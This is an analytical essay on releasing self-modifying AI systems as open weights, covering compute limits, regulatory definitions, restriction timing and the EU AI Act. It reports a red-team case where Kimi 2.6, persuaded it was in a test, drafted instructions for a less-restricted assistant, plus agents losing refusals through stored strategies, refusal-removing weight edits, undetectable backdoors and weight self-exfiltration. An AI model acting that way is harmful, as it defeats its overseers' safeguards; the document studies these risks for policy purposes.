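Even in cybersecurity, it is hard to say whether open-weight models help defenders or attackers more. Lawfare reports that researchers are getting better at finding software flaws with these models, even though they are less capable than the leading closed ones. Attackers can use the same methods. CBS News describes a test in which the security company Mindgard got the open-weight model Kimi 2.6 to drop its safeguards by persuading it that it was in a safe test environment. The model still refused to help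 plan a bombing, but it then wrote instructions for a second assistant with fewer restrictions. Mindgard's researcher warned that such an agent could in theory create a swarm of self-improving agents, though in this test the model wrote instructions for only one other assistant.

None of this evidence compares attackers and defenders who both have self-modifying agents. Such agents might help defenders adapt faster, but unlike an attacker, a hospital or bank can't tolerate an agent that becomes less reliable or loses its safeguards.

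### Secrecy concentrates the gains

If self-improvement works well, whoever controls the best system may gain a large and growing advantage. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. The checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another work only while none of them can vastly outperform the rest. Chan and colleagues warn that people with secret or privileged access to the best systems could threaten existing institutions, and write that the spread of capabilities could help preserve these checks.

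Microsoft's letter makes a commercial version of the argument. Its signatories expect competition to keep AI's gains "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands", and write that open weights let organisations keep the value they create, partly through "self-improving models". The letter mentions such models only once, as a benefit of openness.

A company that hosts a model can also decide who may use it for AI research. The security engineer Niels Provos (2026) gives an example in *The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and disclosed that the model would work less well on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, without showing users when this happened. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. After protests, it changed the policy within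 days and began visibly sending such requests to another model, but customers still could not use Fable 5 for this work.

Open release prevents that kind of control but only partly shares the gains. Suppose one company has 100,000 processors and a university has 100, and both download the same self-improving system. The company can run a thousand times as many experiments. It can also use whatever others publish while keeping its own improvements secret. Since the best open models trail the best closed ones, a company already ahead may gain little from a release that helps its competitors.

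Governments can also keep models secret. Amodei's greatest concern is that an authoritarian state will build a more powerful model than its democratic rivals have, perhaps in secret, and give it only to its army and security services. Open release elsewhere would not reveal such a model or make that state share it.

Spreading the ability to self-improve may also make self-improvement harder to slow down. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a separate letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such an agreement is easier to reach and check among five developers than among five hundred. Bostrom's argument about competition leads to a similar trade-off between preventing dominance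 and being able to pause.

Companies could disclose information about self-improvement without releasing the systems. Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports to governments and auditors on things like how much research AI systems do and how fast algorithms are improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists figures that companies could share with the public, including how they divide research spending between people, data and computing. These disclosures would make it harder for a company to pull far ahead unnoticed. They would not help anyone else catch up, so people who worry mainly about the concentration of power would still have a reason to want open release.

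### A downloaded version stays available

Provos's main argument is that a company building on a hosted model depends on the provider. The company can't keep a copy of the model, and the provider can raise the price, change what the model refuses to do or how it otherwise behaves, or retire it. If the company downloads an open-weight model instead, it can "pin" the model, which means running the exact version it tested for as long as it likes.

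People who have downloaded a model can keep running it when the developer's hosted version is shut off. Days after Fable 5 launched, the US Commerce Department placed it and the related model Mythos 5 under export controls that covered every foreign national, including members of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers worldwide. They returned on 1 July, but any business that had built a product on Fable 5 had to do without it for nearly three weeks.

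Pinning every part of a self-modifying system stops it from modifying itself. Pinning only the weights doesn't guarantee that the system stays as safe as it was, since the coding agent that stored its own strategies became less safe while its weights stayed the same.

The sensible compromise is for operators to save a copy of every version, including its scaffold and notes. Open release has an advantage here because nobody else can delete those copies, while customers of a system that runs entirely on a company's servers depend on that company to keep old versions and offer them. This helps only operators who make the copies and notice when they need them.

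Provos recommends such a loop. He advises companies to save a full record of each task their models perform, including the reasoning, so they can train an open model on the best ones. Closed providers increasingly summarise or withhold that reasoning. His project, IronCurtain, collects such records, and he hopes to use them to train small models for particular steps of a job. The system improves with use, but a person decides when a new version replaces the old one.

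Provos also values being able to audit a model. Someone who holds the files can repeat a test on exactly the same system and study its internal activity. But Semgrep, a security company, warns in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* that nobody has a reliable way to find backdoors, or deliberately planted hidden behaviours, in a model's weights. It adds that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. An audit can therefore show whether a system has changed since it was last tested, which is especially useful if the system can modify itself, but it can't show that the system has no hidden faults.

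### Few people have the computers for a runaway loop

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, thinks AI is nowhere near improving itself in a way that makes each next improvement larger or quicker. That is the most alarming possibility if someone downloads a self-modifying system. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, he calls the idea that AI will start producing better and better AI by itself "nonsense". He argues that a system would also have to improve its training and hardware, and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Someone with a downloaded model and a few processors can do very little of that.

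Cunningham and colleagues offer a more precise account of what a runaway loop requires. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI algorithms, $\dot{A}$ the rate at which it improves, and $C$ the capability of the resulting models. Progress keeps accelerating, without any more people or computers, if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The first term measures the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is weaker once the easy ideas have been found. The second term measures the feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce better models, which then find better algorithms.

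In September, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. If even the leading companies have not reached the threshold, a person with one processor is unlikely to.

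How much a shortage of computers matters depends on whether extra research effort can make up for it. This is the question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu. An invented example shows how much turns on the answer. Let $K$ be the computing power available for experiments and $L$ the amount of research labour, including work by AI systems. Two possible formulas for research output are

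$$Y_1 = \frac{2KL}{K+L} \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y_2 = \left(\frac{\sqrt{K}+\sqrt{L}}{2}\right)^2$$

Both give an output of 1 when $K$ and $L$ are 1. If labour then grows a thousandfold while computing power stays the same, $Y_1$ rises only to about 2, because researchers achieve little when they can't test their ideas, while $Y_2$ rises to about 266. Chan and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on which case is closer to reality. Experiments on small models can sometimes predict what will work on large ones, but perhaps not reliably enough at the frontier. Someone working at home has a further problem because the same few processors must run both the AI researchers and their experiments.

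Experiments in *Self-WSP* support Bentley's point about testing. The software decided which edits to keep by trying them on small batches of practice questions. With batches of 32, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit made the model less accurate on separate questions. With batches of 128 and a stricter rule for keeping edits, this still happened in a third of such rounds on the harder mathematics problems. Better tests need more computing power, so people who have little will keep more bad edits.

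His point about hardware and training is less convincing as a general objection, because the Gödel machines got much better at programming without changing either. His conditions apply to a long series of increasingly powerful models, and a system can make one large, useful improvement without meeting any of them.

Such improvements can be cheap. *Gödel Agent* (2024), which describes an early agent that rewrote its own code, puts the cost of 30 self-modifications at about \$15. The table compares this with later systems. Where researchers reported only the computing time, the cost is an estimate based on a rental price of \$3 per processor-hour.

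| Source | What changed | Size of the run | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gödel Agent* | Its own code | 30 self-modifications | \$15 |
| Fan and colleagues | Weights of a 27-billion-parameter model | One session of about three hours on one processor | \$10 |
| Liu and colleagues, Polyglot | Scaffold | 24 self-edits, about 320 processor-hours | \$1,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, SWE-bench | Scaffold | 24 self-edits, about 770 processor-hours | \$2,300 |
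| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench | Scaffold | 80 rounds | \$22,000 |

Only the last would strain a small company's budget, and once someone publishes a scaffold or edited model, others can reuse it without paying those costs again. These figures cover only successful runs, so someone starting from scratch might spend several times as much. Even so, a lack of computing power would stop few people from improving a scaffold or making small edits to a model's weights.

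Improving a model's scaffold, the software that organises its work, may matter a great deal in some fields. Provos concludes from his own work on finding software flaws that the ability to find them depends more on the scaffold than on any particular frontier model. If he is right, someone could make an open model considerably better at finding flaws without training anything.

The computing-power argument therefore applies well to the repeated training of new and stronger models. According to Chan and colleagues, a single frontier training run can take three months or more, and downloading a model doesn't provide the data centre needed for one. The argument doesn't apply to edits to notes, scaffolds or a few weights. Limited computing power also doesn't prevent accidents, since the agents that lost their safeguards while doing ordinary work needed hardly any extra.

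This argument also applies only to most users, but the danger of a runaway loop depends on the few with the most computers. A government or cloud company could run a downloaded system on thousands of processors. Some of these organisations, such as Google, already have strong models and would gain little from the download. The release would matter more to a group with plenty of chips but no comparable model.

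## Can a rule tell self-modifying systems from other models, and can it be enforced?

A separate rule for self-modifying systems has to define them. A lawmaker could base the definition on mechanism (whether the system edits itself), capability (whether its edits improve it enough to matter) or permission (whether someone has given it write access to itself).

Two examples help test these definitions. One is a coding assistant that saves notes about a user's projects, which is usually harmless. The other is a strong open-weight model that its developer publishes without a scaffold, so it can't change itself until somebody adds one.

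### Three places to draw the line

A rule based on the mechanism would cover the coding assistant, because its notes are lasting changes to the information it uses. It would not cover the strong model, although a user could turn that model into a self-modifying agent on the day of release. The rule would also miss improvement in which no system edits itself. *From AGI to ASI* describes two such routes, one through data and the other through many AI systems that divide up the work and specialise.

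Lawmakers could exempt changes to a system's notes and other light changes. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) rates the typical risk of a change by the part it affects, from low to moderate for memory up to high for weights, and higher still for the procedure that produces the improvements. But it is a design proposal without experiments, and measured results from other work don't follow its order. Stored strategies alone cut the refusals of Shao and colleagues' coding agent by nearly half, whereas Qwen3.5 27B's edits to its own weights mainly led it to finish more of its maths answers.

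A capability rule could cover any system whose self-edits raise its score by more than a set amount. The coding assistant would probably fall below the limit. The strong model's result would depend on the scaffold used in the test, since the same scaffold can help one model far more than another. The rule would also cover the very small model in *Self-WSP*, which more than quadrupled its poor maths score in its best runs but was still too weak to be dangerous. The rule would miss an agent that lost its safeguards without becoming more skilled. Lawmakers could exclude the small model by measuring a system's final capability instead of its gain, but that would be an ordinary capability rule that doesn't consider self-modification.

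Permission is the easiest of the three to check, because an inspector can read it from a system's settings without running a benchmark. It also sets a firm limit on what a system can become. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) showed this with a simple program-repair agent that used no neural network. Each program combined eight yes-or-no inputs through seven logic gates, and each gate could be one of three types. An agent allowed to change four gates could reach $3^4 = 81$ different programs, while one allowed to change all seven could reach $3^7 = 2{,}187$.

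Lu then improved the agent's search by letting it learn from an example of what each failed program got wrong. With all seven gates open, the average number of checks it needed to find the right program fell from 1,094 to about 10. But it could still reach only the same 2,187 programs, because that limit depended on its permissions rather than its skill.

Regulating permission therefore makes sense where a known organisation, such as a bank or a hospital, runs the system. It works badly for open release, because whoever downloads the model sets the permissions. The strong model would pass because it has no write access to itself when its developer publishes it. The coding assistant would fail unless the rule exempted notes.

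| What the rule looks at | A harmless system it would cover | A dangerous system it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A coding assistant that saves notes | A strong open model without a scaffold |
| Capability (gain from self-edits) | A very small model that quadruples a poor maths score | An agent that loses its safeguards without gaining skill |
| Permission | A coding assistant with write access to its notes folder | A strong open model whose users grant write access later |

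Careful drafting would not solve all of these problems. Lu proves that a designer can move a check from the scaffold to the program that verifies the final answer without changing which tasks the system can solve. A later change may then appear to affect one component in the first design and a different one in the second. A law that listed the components a system may not edit could therefore treat the two systems differently even though they behave identically.

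### Weak and strong recursion

In November 2026, Dean Ball proposed a different line, between weak and strong recursion, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. For example, metalsmiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously, which has never happened as far as Ball knows.

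Ball reads METR's study of Anthropic as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of the strong kind. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people did most of the specifying. He also points out that although METR ruled out growth in training computing as the cause, companies have greatly increased the computing they use to run models, which do much of the research work.

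Ball wants laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. He worries that fear of strong recursion will lead to rules against the ordinary use of AI to improve AI. Such rules could also damage safety work, because every frontier company relies on AI to monitor agents, strengthen its security and study how models work.

The worry is reasonable if a law defines recursive self-improvement broadly, and there is no agreed narrow definition. According to Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some leading companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others count only full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the newspaper that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. A ban based on the broad definition would cover that practice. A rule about open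 release threatens it much less, because a company that must test a model before publishing the weights can still use AI in its own laboratory.

Ball also concedes that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year or so than anyone has yet seen, and could significantly raise the risks from the top systems. A rule that applied only to strong recursion would not address either. To manage the risks, he supports outside evaluators inside the largest AI companies, public reports of worrying incidents, strong cybersecurity and audits. These duties depend on which company is developing the model, regardless of whether its recursion is weak or strong.

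He is closer to his opponents on strong recursion than his tone suggests. In September the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, according to BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement*. Both object to AI systems developing their successors without meaningful human oversight.

### The five-level scale

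*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint from September 2026, divides the same territory into five levels. Its authors come from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other Chinese institutions. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes a progression that runs roughly as follows:

1. The system carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed.
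2. It chooses how to improve itself.
3. It decides what new information or experience it needs.
4. It adapts to changes after deployment.
5. It lastingly improves the methods by which AI systems improve.

An improvement counts only if it outlasts a single task and passes to successor systems. The levels measure how much of the work people have handed over, which is a poor guide to danger. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, place their own robot software on the first three levels. In their system, a language model with unchanging weights writes a skill for a robot arm, tries it in simulation and repairs it. The software then freezes the skill and tests it on table layouts drawn only after the freeze. If the skill passes, the software checks before every run that its files haven't changed. Three frozen skills succeeded in 148 of 150 trials without a language model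 running. A release rule that started at level 3 would cover this software, even though its finished skills can't change.

The Darwin Gödel Machine arguably reaches level 5, because each agent inherits the code it uses to edit itself and can rewrite that code. Research at a frontier company where people choose the goals would rank lower, although it produces far more powerful models.

### Would either work as a legal threshold?

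A threshold at strong recursion would depend on facts about how an organisation works, which an inspector can't find in a weights file. Ball wants people to be in control "not just in name but in actual fact", which is hard to measure. Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. According to Mint, this means Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. It isn't obvious what percentage would count as strong recursion. A company could also keep a person in charge of approvals who never rejects anything.

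This is made worse because the change is gradual. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that the Chinese preprint describes "a gradual handover of responsibility rather than a single moment". A legal threshold requires an identifiable moment when a system crosses it, or at least a test that gives the same result whoever applies it.

The top level of the five-level scale is more precise but has two meanings. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains the preprint's distinction between "structural" and "effective" level 5. A system is structurally at level 5 if it changes its own method of improvement and later versions inherit and reuse the change. It is effectively at level 5 only if its successors do better in independent tests with comparable budgets. A law that used the structural meaning would cover experiments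 that achieve very little, while one that used the effective meaning would require a long comparison before anyone knew whether it applied.

Outsiders might not be able to check that comparison for the most important systems. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI help, with substantial uncertainty, and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. Anyone who wants to verify the thresholds for automated AI research in some companies' own policies faces the same difficulty.

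Researchers haven't settled on one scale either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) uses four levels, from 0 to 3, to measure the strength of the evidence instead of the system's autonomy. Its level 3 is a verified gain in the system's ability to improve, whereas level 3 in the Chinese preprint means the system chooses what to learn from. The older terms also vary in meaning. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* traces a tradition in which recursive self-improvement means a growing capacity to improve, so Yampolskiy's "strong" differs from Ball's. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents became better at making agents, but people chose the model, the tests and the selection procedure, so Ball would presumably call it weak.

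A law about how companies develop models could therefore use the concept of strong recursion, if it also gave inspectors access to the laboratories. Companies could use the five levels to report what they have automated. According to CNA, the preprint predicts that progress will vary by field, with software ahead of robotics, so a company would need to report a level for each. A developer could not use either strong recursion or the five levels to determine whether it may publish a particular set of weights.

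### The code is already public

Even if lawmakers agreed on a definition and banned the open release of self-modifying scaffolds, existing copies would remain in circulation. Zhang and colleagues published the Darwin Gödel Machine on GitHub, where about 2,200 users have starred it. After some ordinary set-up, a user can start a run with a single command. They warn on the page that the program runs untrusted, model-written code that could behave destructively even without malicious intent.

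The published version uses OpenAI and Anthropic API keys, so those companies could in principle cut off a user who runs it with their models. The Mendel Gödel Machine, whose code is also public, worked with an open-weight Qwen model, which users can run without an API that a company could cut off.

The idea behind these two programs would still be available if they were removed from the internet. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 agent that improved its own code with little more than basic file-editing tools. A competent programmer could write something similar, and the earlier runs cost between about \$1,000 and \$22,000, so withholding another scaffold of this kind would add little protection. Withholding a much better one might add more, particularly if the improvement came from a long and expensive search that others couldn't easily repeat.

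A rule about use would be even harder to enforce than a rule about publication. Regulators can ask GitHub or Hugging Face to delete a file, but they can't see whether someone's private copy of an agent has permission to edit its own folder. Larger projects are easier to find because they run in data centres, which are larger and fewer than laptops, but monitoring them would still be difficult. BOL News reports that some social media users doubted whether anyone could enforce Bengio's proposed ban, because governments would have to monitor training systems and computing infrastructure around the world.

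### What would a restriction in one country buy?

Restricting the models themselves might do more than restricting scaffolds. Its value depends on how soon somebody elsewhere publishes an equally capable model. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measures this by taking the date on which an open model's weights came out and finding when a public closed model first scored at least as well. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his analysis, gives these delays at release:

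| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |

On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models. It still matched Claude Fable 5.1, the same closed model it had matched on its release 29 days earlier, and no better open model had appeared since. The gap grows by a day each day and shrinks when someone releases a stronger open model, so "about three months" describes one point in a cycle.

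Other measurements give a longer delay. The research group Epoch AI found that the delay has averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla, which advocates open models, estimated 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Estimates vary more with the test than with the analyst. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

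Let $T(c)$ be the first date on which anyone can download a model of capability $c$. A restriction then buys

$$D(c) = T_{\text{with the restriction}}(c) - T_{\text{without it}}(c)$$

Raschka's figures allow a rough calculation for the United States and China, assuming Ergo is typical of American open models today and Kimi K3.1 Pro is typical of Chinese ones.

| Restriction on open release | What happens without it | Time bought |
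|---|---|---|
| United States only | American companies publish models like Ergo | None, because Chinese models arrive first anyway |
| United States only | An American company publishes its best model on launch day | 64–130 days, until a Chinese model matches it |
| China only | Chinese companies publish models like Kimi K3.1 Pro | 175 − 64 = 111 days |
| Both countries | Both keep publishing | Until a developer elsewhere catches up |

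The first row is closest to the present situation. The analysis firm RedMonk found that nearly all the largest and most capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. An American restriction would therefore mainly stop models that are already behind. The second row would matter if a leading American company planned to release its best model openly. On the private benchmarks, a restriction might then gain 8–10 months instead of 2–4.

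These figures also assume that Chinese developers would keep up their pace without American open models to learn from. The evidence for this is indirect. Nathan Lambert argues in his newsletter Interconnects that Kimi K3 is too strong for copying from closed American models to explain more than a relatively small part of its performance. His argument, which he bases on test results, doesn't address how much Chinese developers learn from American open models. CNA reports that the Chinese developer Z.AI will spend about 60% of the net proceeds from a \$5 billion fundraising round on its next models and a "fully self-training system".

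The United States could instead stop its own companies from using Chinese models, as the White House hinted in July. According to figures cited by @IT, these models' share of companies' use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026. A ban would affect many law-abiding businesses, while an attacker could ignore it and download the same files.

An American or Chinese restriction would be more effective if the other country had one too. American restrictions currently add little because Chinese models are available, but if China stopped publishing, American open models would become the next source. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) uses game theory to analyse a related problem, in which two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. He argues that researchers don't yet have clear frameworks for thinking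 about likely outcomes. For open release, the figures above support an agreement over either country acting alone.

Hardware adds more delay for people without a data centre. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3's files are about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla recommends running it on 64 or more processors. On a benchmark index, the best open model that fits on one processor scored 23 points below the top, while the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below. Individuals therefore wait longer than the headline gap suggests, but a government or a large criminal group may not.

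Self-modification can shorten the time open models take to catch up with withheld ones, since an evolved scaffold can make a small open model much better at programming without new training. A rule that restricted the release of models but not scaffolds would therefore cause a shorter delay on tasks like programming.

### What would make the time useful?

A delay protects people only if they do something with it. Cybersecurity offers the clearest case, because defenders with early access to a strong model can find and fix flaws before attackers can download an equivalent. Their head start $H$ is long enough if

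$$H > t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{fix}} + t_{\text{install}}$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that defenders need 30 days to find the important flaws, 15 to fix them and 40 to get the updates onto most computers, or 85 days in all. If defenders get the model 64 days before attackers do, they are three weeks short. Either adding a month to their head start or halving the time for fixing and installing would be enough.

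Finding flaws early can backfire if updates are slow, because a published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a report from October 2026 in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but users had not yet received, and turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases. Defenders must also be able to use the closed models in the meantime, which Hugging Face could not do when safety filters blocked its investigation.

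Developers could use even a short delay to study a self-modifying system before anyone can download it. Shao and colleagues' agent changed so much in three rounds of ordinary tasks that an evaluator with two months could learn a lot about how a system's self-modified versions behave.

Other safety work takes longer. The safety method Bostrom imagines would take six months, slightly longer than the longest delay in Raschka's figures above. A delay of a few months would do little against the engineered virus that worries Amodei unless governments used the time to agree on a longer restriction.

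## How do current laws and company policies treat open models that change after release?

The main AI laws and company safety policies have no separate release rule for systems that modify themselves. Some treat open models differently from closed ones, and several cover later changes to a model or system. But the rules about changes are usually written for changes made by a person or company.

### The European Union's exemptions for open release

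The EU's AI Act regulates both AI models and the systems people build from them. Its definition of an AI system, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so lawmakers expected some systems to change.

The EU AI Act mostly exempts free and open-source systems. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists the exceptions, which are high-risk systems, prohibited practices, and systems with transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI. A researcher who publishes a self-editing coding agent under an open-source licence will therefore usually be exempt, but a company that turns the same code into a hiring tool will not, because the Act lists recruitment among the high-risk uses.

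The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain a separate exemption for general-purpose models that are released openly. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers who release such a model openly don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

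To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, let anyone use, modify and share the model, and not charge for it. A developer whose licence requires large companies to ask permission, as Meta's Llama licences do, does not qualify.

It is unclear whether a developer could forbid self-modification and keep the exemption. The Commission wants everyone to be free to alter the model, but it also accepts proportionate safety terms against uses that pose a significant risk to the public. A ban on putting the model into a self-editing scaffold would restrict both alteration and use. It would also be hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes despite the licence's prohibition.

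Open models lose their exemption if they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a model's training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the European Commission can designate other models because of their capabilities or impact. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks, even if the weights are public. The Commission counts loss of control over a model among the systemic risks. Under its guidelines, serious incidents also include a model copying its own weights out of a company.

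The EU gives open release an advantage for ordinary models but not for the most powerful ones. The duties for powerful models are hard to apply to open release because a developer must keep assessing the model for as long as it is in use, but can't see what happens to downloaded copies. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges this difficulty and emphasizes safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to users. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a recall, which can remove a model from Hugging Face but not from private computers.

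### Does a self-edit create a new provider?

The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a company hosts a model that edits its own weights, presumably the edited version is still the company's model and the company has the same duties for it.

When somebody else modifies a downloaded model, they may become its "provider", the person or organisation legally responsible for it. The Commission considers this justified only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rule of thumb compares the computing used for the modification with the computing used to train the original:

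$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of $10^{23}$ operations for an ordinary model and a third of $10^{25}$ for one with systemic risk.

Each session in which Qwen3.5 27B edited its own weights took about three hours on one graphics processor. If the processor performed $10^{15}$ operations per second, roughly the top speed of an Nvidia H100, it could do at most $10^{15} \times 10{,}800 \approx 10^{19}$ operations in a session. That is far below the lowest limit that could apply under this rule, which is a third of $10^{23}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$.

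| What counts as the modification | Operations per session | Sessions needed to reach the lowest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the arithmetic that changes the weights, at four operations for each of 27 billion weights | About $10^{11}$ | About 300 billion |
| Everything the processor could do in three hours | About $10^{19}$ | About 3,000 |

The first row is probably closer to the Commission's method, which for an ordinary model counts only computing that directly contributes to changing the weights. But even on the more generous count, the processor would have to run at full speed for more than a year to reach the threshold, so nobody who runs an experiment like this would become a provider under the rule of thumb.

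The rule fails here because it is based on the assumption that modifying a model means training it on more data. The amount of computing is a reasonable guide to how much a model changes in training, but not when its weights are edited directly. For example, GPT-6 Astra greatly improved a very small Qwen model's maths score by changing only a tiny fraction of its weights.

A direct edit can also remove a model's safeguards. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, cites research showing that suppressing a single direction in a model's internal activity can stop it from refusing requests. This edit takes very little computing, but it could affect safety more than a month of extra training on medical textbooks.

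The European Commission could still hold a modifier who stays below the one-third threshold responsible, because its guidelines call that figure "indicative" and the legal question is whether the model has changed significantly. The Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible. It says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass one-third. Most people would reasonably rely on that simpler version.

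The test does not cover two other kinds of change. The first is edits to a scaffold, which involve no training, so an agent could greatly improve its programming without using any of the allowance. The second is changes to a model that is kept private. Only someone who places a model on the market can be its provider, so a person who lets a downloaded model rewrite itself at home and shares it with nobody has none of a provider's duties.

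Someone who passed the limit with an ordinary model would have fairly light duties, mainly documenting the modification and any new training data. For a model with systemic risk, they would have to notify the Commission and take on all the duties for the modified version.

### High-risk systems that keep learning

The AI Act deals most directly with self-made changes in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and medical devices. Before putting such a system on the market, a provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements through a conformity assessment. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition doesn't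 depend on who or what makes the change, so it can include a system's changes to itself.

Article 43, as given on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This works like a change control plan, which is approved in advance and specifies which later changes need no new approval.

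In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, imagines a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses the system to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it new kinds of personal data, and adds a feature that analyses video. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment of the system did not anticipate it. Retraining the system on the past year's applications is harder to classify, because it looks like maintenance but could change how well the system works for different groups of people.

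If the hiring system made these changes itself, it could retrain every month without a new assessment, as long as its provider had planned the retraining and the system stayed within the limits the provider had set on accuracy and bias. It would need a new assessment if it wrote a video feature that nobody had planned.

The exception therefore suits a system that changes in narrow ways much better than one that modifies itself in open-ended ways. A provider can specify which files an agent may edit and which test results it must maintain, but can't list in advance the edits that an agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine will make. The limits also need to cover more than changes to the weights, because restricting only those would not have preserved the refusals of Shao and colleagues' coding agent.

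Providers may be tempted to write broad plans. CERRE points out that the scope of the first assessment is a strategic choice, because it determines how much will need reassessment later. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, apart from biometrics, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body. A company could therefore approve its own broad plan, though authorities could challenge it later.

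CERRE also points out that AI systems can become less safe in combination even when each one stays within its own plan for updates. For example, a hospital might use one system to estimate the risk of surgery and pass its score to a second system that monitors patients afterwards. An update to the first system could follow its plan and make it more accurate, but shift its scores so much that the second system misses warning signs. An agent that edits its memory, tools and instructions separately could have the same problem inside a single product.

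General-purpose systems fit these rules even less well. They usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved baseline to compare later versions with. A company that gives such a system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. But CERRE notes that an agent might start doing high-risk work without anyone having chosen that purpose, a situation the rule fits poorly.

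It is also unclear who becomes responsible when a system substantially modifies itself. Under the Act, a third party that makes such a modification becomes the new provider, and a provider must be a person, company, public authority or other body. A hospital that installs a new feature has clearly modified its system. If the system writes the feature itself on the hospital's computers, one could argue that the hospital made the change by letting the system run, or that the original developer did by designing it to edit itself. This matters a great deal for open releases because the developer may not know that the hospital exists.

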